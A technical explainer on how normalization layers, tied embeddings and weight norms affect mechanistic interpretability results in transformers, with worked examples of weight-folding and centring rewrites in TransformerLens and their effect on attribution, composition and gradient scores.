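# How normalization, weight norms and tied embeddings change the mechanisms that interpretability finds

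## Normalization layers, embeddings and the tools of interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. They usually study transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They aim to describe a mechanism, which is an account of which components compute what, and how, that has been tested by intervening on those components. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists safety, fairness and reducing errors in critical settings among the reasons for wanting such accounts.

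Transformer designers choose how and where the network rescales its vectors, whether one matrix or two connects the vocabulary to the rest of the network, and how strictly training limits the size of the weights. They usually make these choices to stabilize training or reduce the number of parameters, but the choices can also affect what interpretability researchers find. Training under a different design may produce a different mechanism. Or the network may compute exactly the same function with different numbers in its weights and internal vectors, in which case only the description of the mechanism changes. These two cases are easy to confuse because researchers see different weights in both.

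### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one row of $d$ numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. The row for a token starts off a running vector at that token's position, and researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer then has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, using several heads that run side by side with their own weights. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on each position separately. Either kind of block takes in the stream, computes something, and adds the result back:

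$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

After the last block, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Every block adds its output to the token's vector, so the final vector is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. It therefore makes sense to ask how much one head contributed to a prediction, although normalization complicates the answer.

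### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) passed a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that vector lengths rose from layer to layer and varied widely between tokens. The normalization layers reduced the variation between tokens by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the model.

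Two kinds of layer do this job in language models. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ entries of $x$, they are:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta \qquad\qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

The gain $\gamma$ is a learned multiplier for each coordinate, $\beta$ is a learned bias, and $\odot$ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Implementations also add a tiny constant under the square root to prevent division by zero.

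The vector $x = (1, 2, 3, 6)$ has mean 3 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.87$, so LayerNorm with gain 1 and bias 0 gives about (-1.07, -0.53, 0, 1.60). Its root mean square is $\sqrt{12.5} \approx 3.54$, so RMSNorm with the same gain and bias gives about (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70).

Adding 10 to every entry gives (11, 12, 13, 16). The mean rises to 13 but the deviations from it don't change, so LayerNorm returns the same four numbers as before. RMSNorm now divides by 13.13 and returns (0.84, 0.91, 0.99, 1.22). Multiplying the original vector by 10 instead changes neither output.

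Adding 10 to every entry moves the input along the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), which Gupta and colleagues call the uniform vector. They describe LayerNorm, before gain and bias, as three steps: remove the component along the uniform vector, scale what remains to length 1, and multiply by $\sqrt{d}$. RMSNorm skips the first step. Both outputs above have length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, but only RMSNorm preserved the direction of the input. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* that the two layers agree when the entries of $x$ already average zero, because there is then nothing to remove.

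### Where the norm sits

The original 2017 transformer normalized the residual stream after adding each block's output to it. Later designs normalize a block's input, its output, or both, but not the stream itself.

| Placement | Update of the stream | Example |
|---|---|---|
| post-norm | Norm(x + F(x)) | the original transformer |
| pre-norm | x + F(Norm(x)) | GPT-2 (OpenAI), Llama 3 (Meta) |
| output norm | x + Norm(F(x)) | OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) |
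| sandwich norm | x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | Gemma 2 (Google DeepMind) |

The literature names these norms inconsistently. Google's report, *Gemma 2* (2024), lists the second norm as "post-norm", although it acts on the block's output before the addition. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as the name for sandwich norm and counts OLMo 2 as an instance. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) contradicts this, stating that OLMo 2 normalizes the outputs of attention and MLP "instead of the inputs". It is the more reliable source here because the model's developers wrote it.

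Under pre-norm, a block can add a vector of any size to the residual stream, and the vector stays there until a later block cancels it. Kim and colleagues found that the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth in trained pre-norm models, but only about linearly under sandwich norm. Massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, are also found mostly in pre-norm models.

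A norm on the attention output complicates attribution because it divides the joint output of all heads by a single number, so the amount one head adds to the stream depends on the other heads' outputs. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) works this out for Gemma 2, where every head's contribution has two scale factors, one from the norm before attention and one from the norm after it. An attribution that omits the second factor will usually get the size of a head's contribution wrong. Gemma 2 also stores its gain as an offset from 1, so a stored value of 0 means a gain of 1.

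QK-norm is applied inside attention, where each head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it may attend to. The dot product of query and key determines how much attention each token gets. Queries or keys with large norms produce extreme scores, which can destabilize training, so QK-norm normalizes both before the dot product. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) proposed doing this separately for each head. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) points out that OLMo 2 instead computes one root mean square over the queries of all heads in a layer. In that version, an unusually large query in one head shrinks the queries of the other heads.

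*Cracks in the Foundation* also warns that output norm without QK-norm can make training diverge, which helps explain why models tend to adopt the two together. This makes it harder to learn what either does by itself. In *QK-Norm*, an online explainer, Raschka notes that OLMo 2's developers moved the norm and added QK-norm in the same comparison, so their plot of smoother training doesn't show which change was responsible.

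### Tied embeddings and limits on weight size

A model with tied embeddings uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so that $W_U = W_E^\top$, while an untied model learns two separate matrices. Tying saves a lot of parameters in small models. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate that the embedding matrices hold over 73% of the parameters in EleutherAI's smallest Pythia model and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

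Tying also restricts what the network can do without its blocks. If we ignore the final norm, the direct route from input token to logits is the matrix $W_E W_U$. In a tied model this becomes $W_E W_E^\top$, which is symmetric, so the direct score for "Francisco" after "San" equals the score for "San" after "Francisco". Word order in English is not symmetric, so the blocks of a tied model have to supply the asymmetry, which an untied model can keep in the two matrices. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) is a rare case where interpretability influenced the design. It left the embeddings untied because earlier work had suggested that this makes interpretability research easier.

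Weight decay is the common way to keep weights small. Each training step multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1; with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, the factor is 0.9999. Gradient updates also change the weights to reduce the loss, and their final size depends on the balance between the two. Two models with the same decay setting may therefore have different norms. Under a hard weight-norm constraint, the training code rescales the weights to a fixed length after every step, so two constrained models have equal norms by construction. Developers also apply decay to different parts of a network. *OLMoE* (2024) reports decay on all parameters of a model in the OLMo family, including embeddings and RMSNorm gains, whereas the related OLMo 2 was trained without decay on its embeddings.

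### The tools

Direct logit attribution relies on the residual stream being a sum of component outputs. A researcher takes the dot product of the vector that one head or MLP added at the last position and the unembedding column for a token, which gives that component's direct contribution to the token's logit. The final norm complicates this because it divides the whole sum by a number that depends on every component. Researchers usually compute this number on the real input and then hold it fixed.

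Fixing the divisor hides how removing one component rescales the contributions of the others. Suppose one component wrote (1, 2, 3, 0) and another wrote (0, 0, 0, 6), which add up to the example vector (1, 2, 3, 6). With the RMSNorm divisor fixed at 3.54, the first component contributes (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 0) to the normalized vector. If the second component is actually deleted, the divisor drops to 1.87 and the first component's contribution becomes (0.53, 1.07, 1.60, 0), almost twice as large, although it wrote the same vector.

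The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final norm and the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, $\text{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U$, to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there. This assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, and often they don't. Before the norm and unembedding, the tuned lens applies a learned correction, $A_l h_l + b_l$, trained separately for each layer to bring the prediction as close as possible to the model's final output.

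Activation patching is a causal test in which a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's output from the first run into the second, and measures the change in the prediction. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, patching a single MLP output changes the answer from "Italy" to "France".

Component ablation instead removes a component's output from a trained model and replaces it with zeros, the component's average output, or its output on another input. Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeros can push the network into states that never occur on normal text, in which case the damage is weak evidence of the component's ordinary role. A later normalization layer adds to the problem because removing one vector rescales all the others, as in the example.

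Single coordinates of a network's vectors often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these. It is a small second network that rebuilds an activation vector $z$ from a much longer list of features, few of them active at a time:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big((z - b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat z = hW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes $\|z-\hat z\|^2 + \alpha\|h\|_1$, the squared error plus a penalty on the total feature activity, and researchers then try to interpret each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ as the direction of one feature. The result depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles and the feature directions have fixed length, the error term grows fourfold while the penalty only doubles, so the same $\alpha$ produces less sparsity. Two autoencoders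 may therefore find different features in models whose activations differ only in scale, unless researchers standardize the activations first.

In a training ablation, unlike a component ablation, researchers retrain the model from scratch with one design choice changed. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports many such runs of a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, most of them trained on 100 billion tokens. Reducing weight decay from 0.1 to 0, for instance, raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.1 to 10.4. These experiments are expensive, but they provide the most direct evidence on whether a design choice changes what a network learns.

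### Which models the findings come from

Much of the published work concerns a handful of open model families.

| Family | Norm type | Norm placement | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm | pre-norm | tied |
| Pythia | LayerNorm | pre-norm, attention and MLP in parallel | untied |
| Llama 3 | RMSNorm | pre-norm | untied (small Llama 3.2 models: tied) |
| Gemma 2 | RMSNorm | sandwich norm | tied |
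| OLMo 2 | RMSNorm | output norm, plus QK-norm | untied |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | RMSNorm | pre-norm, plus QK-norm | tied up to 4B, untied from 8B |

The entries for Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 come from the developers' reports, except for OLMo 2's untied embeddings, which Lopardo and colleagues report. They are also the source for embedding tying in Qwen3, GPT-2 and Llama 3, while *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) is the source for the Llama 3.2 exception. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3's norms, and Gupta and colleagues list the norm types of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3. Pythia's norm placement is inferred from Biderman and colleagues, who say that its architecture largely follows GPT-3, and Jiang and colleagues, who describe the GPT series as pre-norm.

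A model's family name is not enough to identify its architecture, because designs change between generations. *Gemma* (2024) describes Gemma 1, which normalized only the input to each block; the norm placement changed in Gemma 2. The first OLMo also normalized only the inputs, using LayerNorm without learned parameters. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 keeps the output norm and QK-norm, while Qwen3.5 uses ordinary attention in only one layer out of four and Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent alternative, in the rest.

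The table can suggest why a mechanism found in one model family does not appear in another, but it cannot establish the cause, because the families differ in several ways at once. GPT-2 and Pythia are both pre-norm and use the same norm type, but only GPT-2 ties its embeddings. They also differ in training data, and Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel, so an MLP cannot use the output of the attention block in its own layer. Comparing Pythia with Llama 3 to isolate the effect of norm type has the same problem.

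### A new mechanism or a new description

Algebra can show, without any experiment, when a change to the weights changes only the description of a model. Multiplying the last weight matrix of an OLMo 2 block by 3 leaves the model's output the same, apart from the effect of the tiny constant under the square root, because the norm after the matrix divides the 3 out. The same change makes a Llama 3 block write three times as much into the residual stream, which changes the function it computes. A researcher who ranks blocks by the size of their weights is therefore measuring something real in Llama 3 but, for this matrix in OLMo 2, almost nothing.

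Switching between LayerNorm and RMSNorm can change only a model's coordinates, or it can change the mechanisms the model learns. Jiang and colleagues show how to convert a trained pre-norm model from LayerNorm to RMSNorm without altering any output, by subtracting the mean from everything that enters the stream. For example, the stream vector (1, 2, 3, 6) becomes (-2, -1, 0, 3), and RMSNorm turns that into (-1.07, -0.53, 0, 1.60), the same result that LayerNorm gives for the original vector. Every coordinate of the stream vector changes, but the mechanism stays the same. Ordinary RMSNorm models lack the step that removes the mean, as Jiang and colleagues note, so training can use a direction that LayerNorm would have discarded. Llama 3, which uses RMSNorm, might therefore have learned different things with LayerNorm.

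Whether training uses this freedom has to be tested experimentally, and a single pair of runs is weak evidence because networks trained from different random seeds differ anyway. Kim and colleagues trained each model with five seeds for this reason. Changes that affect only how a network is described don't require repeated runs, and researchers often make them on purpose. For example, Sun and colleagues omit the gain from their RMSNorm formula because the next weight matrix can absorb it. Interpretability researchers call this folding.

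## Rewriting a model's weights without changing what it computes

Folding the gain into the next weight matrix is one of four rewrites that researchers often apply to a model before they analyse it. TransformerLens, an open-source library for looking inside language models, applied all four by default until April 2026. In a pre-norm LayerNorm model such as GPT-2, none of them changes the predicted probabilities, apart from rounding. But they change the weights, and some also change the residual stream, the logits or the outputs of single heads, so two people can study the same model and publish different measurements.

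### The four rewrites

Let $n(x)$ be the normalized vector before the gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ act on it. A linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ that reads the stream through the norm computes

$$(n(x)\odot\gamma+\beta)\,W+b \;=\; n(x)\,\text{diag}(\gamma)W+(\beta W+b)$$

where $\text{diag}(\gamma)$ is the matrix with the gain on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The right-hand side describes a norm with gain 1 and bias 0, followed by a layer with weights $W'=\text{diag}(\gamma)W$ and bias $b'=\beta W+b$. The norm before attention feeds the query, key and value matrices, so all three have to absorb its gain.

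Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, the norm is an RMSNorm with gain (2, 0.5), and two MLP neurons have input weights (1, 4) and (4, 1). Folding the gain into the weights turns them into (2, 2) and (8, 0.5). If the normalized input before the gain is $(p, q)$, the first neuron receives $2p+2q$ and the second $8p+0.5q$, both before and after folding. But the cosine similarity of the weight vectors (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) rises from 8/17 ≈ 0.47 to 17/22.7 ≈ 0.75. A researcher who groups neurons by their weights might therefore put these two in different groups before folding and in the same group afterwards.

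The folded cosine is better to report than the raw one. Gain and weights affect the output only through their product, so the raw cosine depends on how training happened to split that product between them. Folding removes this dependence by fixing the gain at 1. The folded cosine of 0.75 still measures only how similar the weights are. It equals the correlation between the two neurons' inputs only if the normalized coordinates average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

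LayerNorm allows a further simplification because the entries of $n(x)$ sum to zero. Adding the same number to every entry of a neuron's input weights therefore has no effect, and TransformerLens subtracts the mean of those weights as part of folding. If the norm in the example were a LayerNorm, this would turn (2, 2) into (0, 0). The neuron would then receive only its bias for every token, which is not obvious from either (1, 4) or (2, 2).

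The second rewrite centres the weights that write to the residual stream: the token and position embeddings and the output matrices of attention and MLP. Each row loses its mean, so that

$$W_{\text{out}}\;\to\;W_{\text{out}}C,\qquad C=I-\tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the uniform vector, and the output biases lose their means too. This works because every later reader applies LayerNorm, which ignores the mean anyway. Jiang and colleagues prove that the stream stays centred if and only if the starting vector and every block's output are centred. They also give the reverse conversion, which adds arbitrary multiples of the uniform vector back to the weights. An unprocessed LayerNorm model is thus one of infinitely many with the same outputs and different stream vectors. Centring the earlier example vector, (1, 2, 3, 6), shortens it from 7.07 to 3.74. A plot of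 stream length against depth may look quite different after this step.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) combines the two rewrites to express a pre-norm LayerNorm transformer as an RMSNorm transformer whose norms have no parameters. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) extends the centring step to other networks by tracing the input of each LayerNorm backwards. If every branch leads to a linear layer, with only multiplication by constants in between, the centring can move into those layers.

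The third rewrite centres the unembedding. It subtracts each row's mean over the vocabulary from that row of $W_U$, and does the same to any bias, which turns the logits $z$ into $z-\text{mean}(z)$. For example, logits of (5, 3, 1) become (2, 0, -2), and softmax gives about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 for both. Centring is useful in direct logit attribution because a component that adds the same amount to every logit has no influence on the prediction, and centring reduces its contribution to each logit to zero.

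The last rewrite concerns value biases, which some models add to the vectors that attention averages. The attention weights $a_j$ at a position sum to 1, so the bias passes through the average unchanged:

$$\sum_j a_j\,(x_jW_V+b_V)=\sum_j a_j\,x_jW_V+b_V$$

Each head therefore adds the constant $b_VW_O$ at every position, regardless of where it attends. Folding sets $b_V$ to zero and adds these constants, summed over heads, to the layer's output bias, which leaves the layer's output unchanged. But zeroing one head's output removes that head's constant from the original model and leaves it in the rewritten one, so the same ablation can give different results in the two models even though the intact models produce the same outputs.

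| Rewrite | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fold gain and bias | stream, logits, probabilities | weights and biases that read the stream |
| Centre writing weights | logits, probabilities | writing weights, stream vectors and their lengths |
| Centre the unembedding | stream, differences between logits, probabilities | unembedding, raw logits |
| Fold value biases | stream, logits, probabilities | biases, outputs of single heads |

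*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) notes that centring, gain and bias can all move into neighbouring layers, but the division by the standard deviation cannot, because it depends on the input. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures connections between components from folded and centred weights alone, and explains why this can still work. The divisor is one number per position, so it rescales everything a given component reads by the same factor, without changing the ranking of its inputs. Components in different layers have different divisors, so comparing connection strengths across layers requires activations as well as weights.

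### Where the rewrites fail

Centring the writing weights changes the function of a model trained with RMSNorm, such as Llama 3. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the next layer receives a different input. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*, a listing of the library's version 2 source code, shows that the old loader skipped this step for RMSNorm models and logged a warning. Subtracting means from the reading weights also changes the function, for the same reason. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users should disable that subtraction, along with bias folding, when they fold an RMSNorm.

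The gain of an output norm can't be merged into a neighbouring linear layer, so a researcher has to keep it as a separate step. In OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, it acts on a block's output after the division and just before the addition to the stream. Suppose a block produces (1, 1), whose root mean square is 1, and the gain is (2, 0.5), so the block adds (2, 0.5) to the stream. If we multiply the gain into the block's last matrix instead, the matrix produces (2, 0.5), the norm divides by 1.46, and the block adds (1.37, 0.34), which has the right direction but the wrong length. Multiplying the gain into later layers fails too, because they read the sum of all contributions and would apply this block's gain to the others.

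QK-norm undermines a shortcut for describing attention. Without it, and leaving aside biases and position encodings, the score between tokens $x$ and $y$ is $xW_QW_K^\top y^\top/\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the size of the head. The product $W_QW_K^\top$ therefore determines all the scores, and researchers often study it in place of the two matrices. With an RMSNorm on each head's queries and keys, the score becomes

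$$\frac{xW_Q\,\text{diag}(\gamma_Q\odot\gamma_K)\,W_K^\top y^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}\;\text{rms}(xW_Q)\;\text{rms}(yW_K)}$$

The two divisors in QK-norm depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 1), so their dot product is 2. Doubling the query's first coordinate and halving the key's gives (2, 1) and (0.5, 1), whose dot product is still 2. After QK-norm with gain 1, the first pair still gives 2, but the second gives 1.6. Conversely, tripling $W_Q$ triples the product of the two matrices but doesn't change the normalized scores. In OLMo 2, where the heads in a layer share a divisor, the scores stay fixed only if the queries of every head triple together.

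Folding the final norm's gain into the unembedding is also valid when the embeddings are tied, but it hides the tying. The logits of a tied model are $n(x)\,\text{diag}(\gamma)W_E^\top$, if the final norm has no bias. Folding replaces the unembedding with $\text{diag}(\gamma)W_E^\top$ and leaves the input embedding unchanged, so the two matrices no longer match. Anyone who inspects only the processed weights could conclude that the model was untied. In an RMSNorm model, the product $W_E\,\text{diag}(\gamma)W_E^\top$ is still symmetric, which is a sign of tying, but it's easier to check the original configuration.

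Centring the unembedding also requires that the logits go straight into the softmax. Gemma 2 first passes them through a tanh function, a step called soft-capping, so adding the same constant to every logit before the tanh no longer shifts them all equally after it. The version 2 loader turned centring off for models with soft-capping.

Rounding error matters less, although the old loader came with a recommendation to use unprocessed weights at reduced precision. Jiang and colleagues note that floating-point arithmetic cannot keep the residual stream's mean at exactly zero, but they converted a large pretrained vision transformer with no change in accuracy on the ImageNet validation set.

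### The change in TransformerLens 3.0

TransformerLens stopped processing weights by default on 17 April 2026. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a new loader, TransformerBridge, that wraps the original Hugging Face model and keeps its raw weights. Earlier versions rebuilt every model in one shared implementation, which made new architectures slow to add and allowed discrepancies. The old loader still folds and centres weights, but Larson plans to remove it in the next major version. According to the migration guide, making weight processing opt-in is the biggest change in behaviour. Someone who switches a script to the new loader without enabling weight processing will analyse different matrices than before.

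Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the four rewrites, and users can turn each one off separately. The call overwrites the weights, so users have to reload the model to get the originals back. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* also describes exceptions in the older names for hooks, the points in the code where a researcher reads or edits activations. The hooks for the input to attention normally return the stream before normalization. For OLMo 2 they return the stream after attention, because its norm sits elsewhere in the block. A script that runs without errors on both GPT-2 and OLMo 2 may therefore be comparing activations from two different places. DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1, which compress keys and values together, have no hooks for separate query, key and value inputs.

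The same page recommends compatibility mode for direct logit attribution on the grounds that raw weights produce "different (wrong) attributions". This is true of the library's attribution function, but not of raw weights in general. The direct contribution of a component's output $c$ to the logit of token $t$ is

$$\frac{c-\text{mean}(c)}{\sigma}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,W_U[:,t]$$

where $\sigma$ comes from the whole stream and an RMSNorm model omits the subtraction and uses its root mean square for $\sigma$. The answer is the same whether the gain belongs to the norm or to the unembedding. But the function `logit_attrs`, as listed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, centres the component if the model uses LayerNorm, divides by the stored scale and multiplies by the unembedding column. It never applies the gain, so it needs an unembedding that already contains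 it.

The error can change how components rank. For example, an RMSNorm model might have final gain (2, 0.5), an unembedding column (1, 4), and two components equal to (1, 0) and (0, 1) after division by the RMS. Each contributes 2 to the logit, but with raw weights `logit_attrs` returns 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The old loader could produce the same error even with folding switched on, because it skipped folding for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many MLPs. This was a limit of the software, although the loader's warning said that the norm weights "can't be folded" in these models. They can be folded algebraically because the experts and the router that chooses between them normally apply linear layers directly to the normalized vector.

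Attributions from raw weights may differ from those in compatibility mode even when both are correct, because the raw-weight attributions include whatever a component adds equally to every logit, and each head keeps its value bias. Measuring contributions to the difference between two tokens' logits removes the first discrepancy. The library's own logit-lens code gives valid results with raw weights because it applies the model's complete final norm, including the gain, although the page lists the logit lens among the analyses that need processed weights.

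The logits change in compatibility mode because centring the unembedding shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount. The page also states that after folding, "logits will not match HF" (Hugging Face), but the mismatch isn't caused by folding, which the page itself describes as mathematically equivalent. Log-probabilities should still agree up to rounding, and so should the logits if the user sets `center_unembed` to false. Comparing log-probabilities before and after processing is therefore a good test, since a discrepancy larger than rounding error means that some step changed the function, as centring an RMSNorm model would.

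### Measures that depend on the rewrite

A function-preserving rewrite can alter several common measurements besides the cosine in the first example. One is the Composition Score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021 to find heads that read what earlier heads write. It multiplies the matrix through which the first head writes by the matrix through which the second reads, and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that the score changes substantially when TransformerLens processes the weights. One reason is that the later head reads the stream through a norm, so the gain belongs between the two matrices, but the raw product omits it.

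Their alternative, the Projection Kernel, ignores the size of the weights and measures how much the subspaces that two heads write to and read from overlap. In GPT-2 small, the two measures agree well over all pairs of heads, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between -0.25 and 0.19. Researchers usually look only at these top pairs, and among them the Projection Kernel recovered more of the connections that earlier work had found by intervening on the model. It still depends on folding, because an uneven gain that turns the direction (1, 4) into (2, 2) can also tilt the subspace that a head reads from.

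Gradient scores have the same weakness. Researchers use the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's weights to estimate the head's importance with little compute. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied a head's query weights by $c$ and its key weights by $1/c$, which leaves every attention score unchanged in a model without QK-norm. This multiplies the query gradients by $1/c$ and the key gradients by $c$. If the squared gradient norms start at $A$ for the keys and $B$ for the queries, the combined squared score becomes $Ac^2+B/c^2$, which grows without limit as $c$ increases or approaches zero. Kim proves that, as long as these gradients are not zero, choosing a suitable $c$ for each head can produce any ranking of the heads.

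Kim tested this in 66 layers of text classifiers, first checking that predictions had not changed and then comparing the rankings. Kim also tested a similar rescaling of the value and output weights. In the median layer, only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. The largest effect on accuracy was in ELECTRA, a BERT-style model, on a sentiment task. Kim removed the 22 heads with the lowest gradient scores from each of two versions that made identical predictions. The two lists differed in four heads. Accuracy was 50.92% after removing the heads chosen using the original weights and 94.84% after removing those chosen using the rescaled weights, so the original weights don't necessarily give the right ranking.

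These results show that raw gradient scores do not depend only on the function a model computes. They are weaker evidence of how far published rankings are off, because Kim chose the rescalings. In eight public models, the factors needed to balance the paired matrices were mild, between 0.84 and 1.08. But even the mildest rescalings Kim tried changed some choices, and engineers deliberately rescale weights when they compress models.

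Kim tried three remedies. The first measures the effect of removing a head. The second multiplies the gradient norm of each weight block by the block's own norm, so that $c$ cancels. The third rescales each pair of matrices to equal norms before computing gradients. All three ranked the same three heads highest in all 66 comparisons. But this agreement doesn't make the choice a good one, and Kim points out that removing those heads can still damage the model.

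Kim left normalization out of the tests because many rewrites that involve it are only approximate. Folding a gain into the weights is exact, though. By the chain rule, the gradient for the folded weights is the old gradient divided by the gain, coordinate by coordinate. With a gain of (2, 0.5), a gradient of (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2), and its length rises from 1.41 to 2.06.

The same objection applies to activations. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the hidden vectors of small image classifiers by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, which left predictions unchanged. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. The ten nearest neighbours of each vector before and after the change had a mean Jaccard overlap (shared items divided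 by all items in either set) of 0.72. For two sets of ten, that corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours, so about 16% changed, rather than the roughly 28% Cain infers. In a network trained on colour photographs, a more distorting matrix gave 37% of the vectors a new nearest neighbour.

Cain proposes whitening the vectors, which rescales them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally over a dataset. This replaces the dependence on the matrix with a dependence on the dataset. Cain's experiments cover only one hidden layer in each of two small networks without residual streams. A transformer's normalization layers rule out most such matrices (rotations are the main exception, under RMSNorm), so neighbours in a residual stream are less arbitrary than Cain's percentages suggest.

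### What to state

A paper reporting a weight-based result needs to give the exact model, software version and loading function, because the same library now returns different weights depending on the loader. It also needs to give the setting used for each rewrite. "Default preprocessing" isn't enough, since the defaults have changed and the old loader skipped steps for some architectures after logging a warning that few readers of a paper will see. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* is a good example of the detail required. It writes out the folded matrix, explains the centring and identifies the per-position scale as the part it could not remove.

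For models with output norms or QK-norm, the author should also explain where the remaining gains enter the calculation. For an attribution, the author should say whether the final scale was held fixed or recomputed, and whether the target was a single logit or the difference between two. If the result depends on gradients, the author should say which version of the weights the gradients refer to, and if it depends on whitened vectors, which dataset supplied the statistics. The author should also report the numerical precision and the largest difference between log-probabilities before and after processing, so that readers can confirm that the rewritten model computes the same thing as the original.

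## Whether single coordinates mean anything under LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Interpretability papers often name single coordinates, such as the ten entries of the residual stream that contribute most to a refusal. These names can be arbitrary. If one model holds a quantity in coordinate 304, another with different weights but identical outputs may hold it in coordinate 17 with the opposite sign, so the number is only a label. Or the other model may spread the quantity over all its coordinates, so that no single coordinate holds it. The type of normalization determines which of these equivalent models exist.

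### What each norm allows

Suppose we multiply every stream vector $x$ by an orthogonal matrix $G$, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. To compensate, we change the weights that read the stream from $W$ to $G^\top W$ and the weights that write to it from $W_{\text{out}}$ to $W_{\text{out}}G$. Unless the norm prevents it, every reading layer then computes the same as before, because $(xG)(G^\top W)=xW$, so queries, keys, values and MLP neurons don't change.

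RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, which $G$ leaves unchanged. But its gain, written as a diagonal matrix, has to become

$$G^\top\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,G$$

and a norm can store only a diagonal matrix. With gain (2, 0.5), a rotation by 45 degrees produces 1.25 on the diagonal and -0.75 off it, so no RMSNorm can represent the result. Swapping the two coordinates only swaps their gains, and flipping a coordinate's sign leaves its gain alone. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that these signed permutations are the only orthogonal changes allowed, provided no two coordinates have equal gains in every norm. Five public models met this condition. One norm in Llama 3.2 1B gives 345 coordinates the same gain, but no pair of coordinates matches across all the norms.

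LayerNorm allows fewer sign flips than RMSNorm because it subtracts the mean. Flipping the sign of the last entry in the earlier example vector, (1, 2, 3, 6), gives (1, 2, 3, -6). RMSNorm then returns (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, -1.70), which is its old output with the last sign flipped. LayerNorm would have to return (-1.07, -0.53, 0, -1.60) to do the same, but it returns (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, -1.70) because the flip lowers the mean from 3 to 0. Flipping all four signs together does flip every sign in LayerNorm's output, if the bias changes sign too.

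Folding the gain into the weights that follow removes the diagonal matrix, and RMSNorm then commutes with any orthogonal $G$. LayerNorm also multiplies the vector by the centring matrix $C$, so it requires $GC=CG$, which holds exactly when $G$ maps the all-ones vector to itself or its negative.

| Norm | Gain kept in the norm | Gain and bias folded |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | permute coordinates, flip any signs | any rotation or reflection |
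| LayerNorm | permute coordinates, flip all signs together | any that preserves the all-ones direction up to sign |

Converting a LayerNorm model to RMSNorm also allows the remaining rotations. The right-hand column doesn't apply to OLMo 2 or Gemma 2, because their output-norm gains can't be folded.

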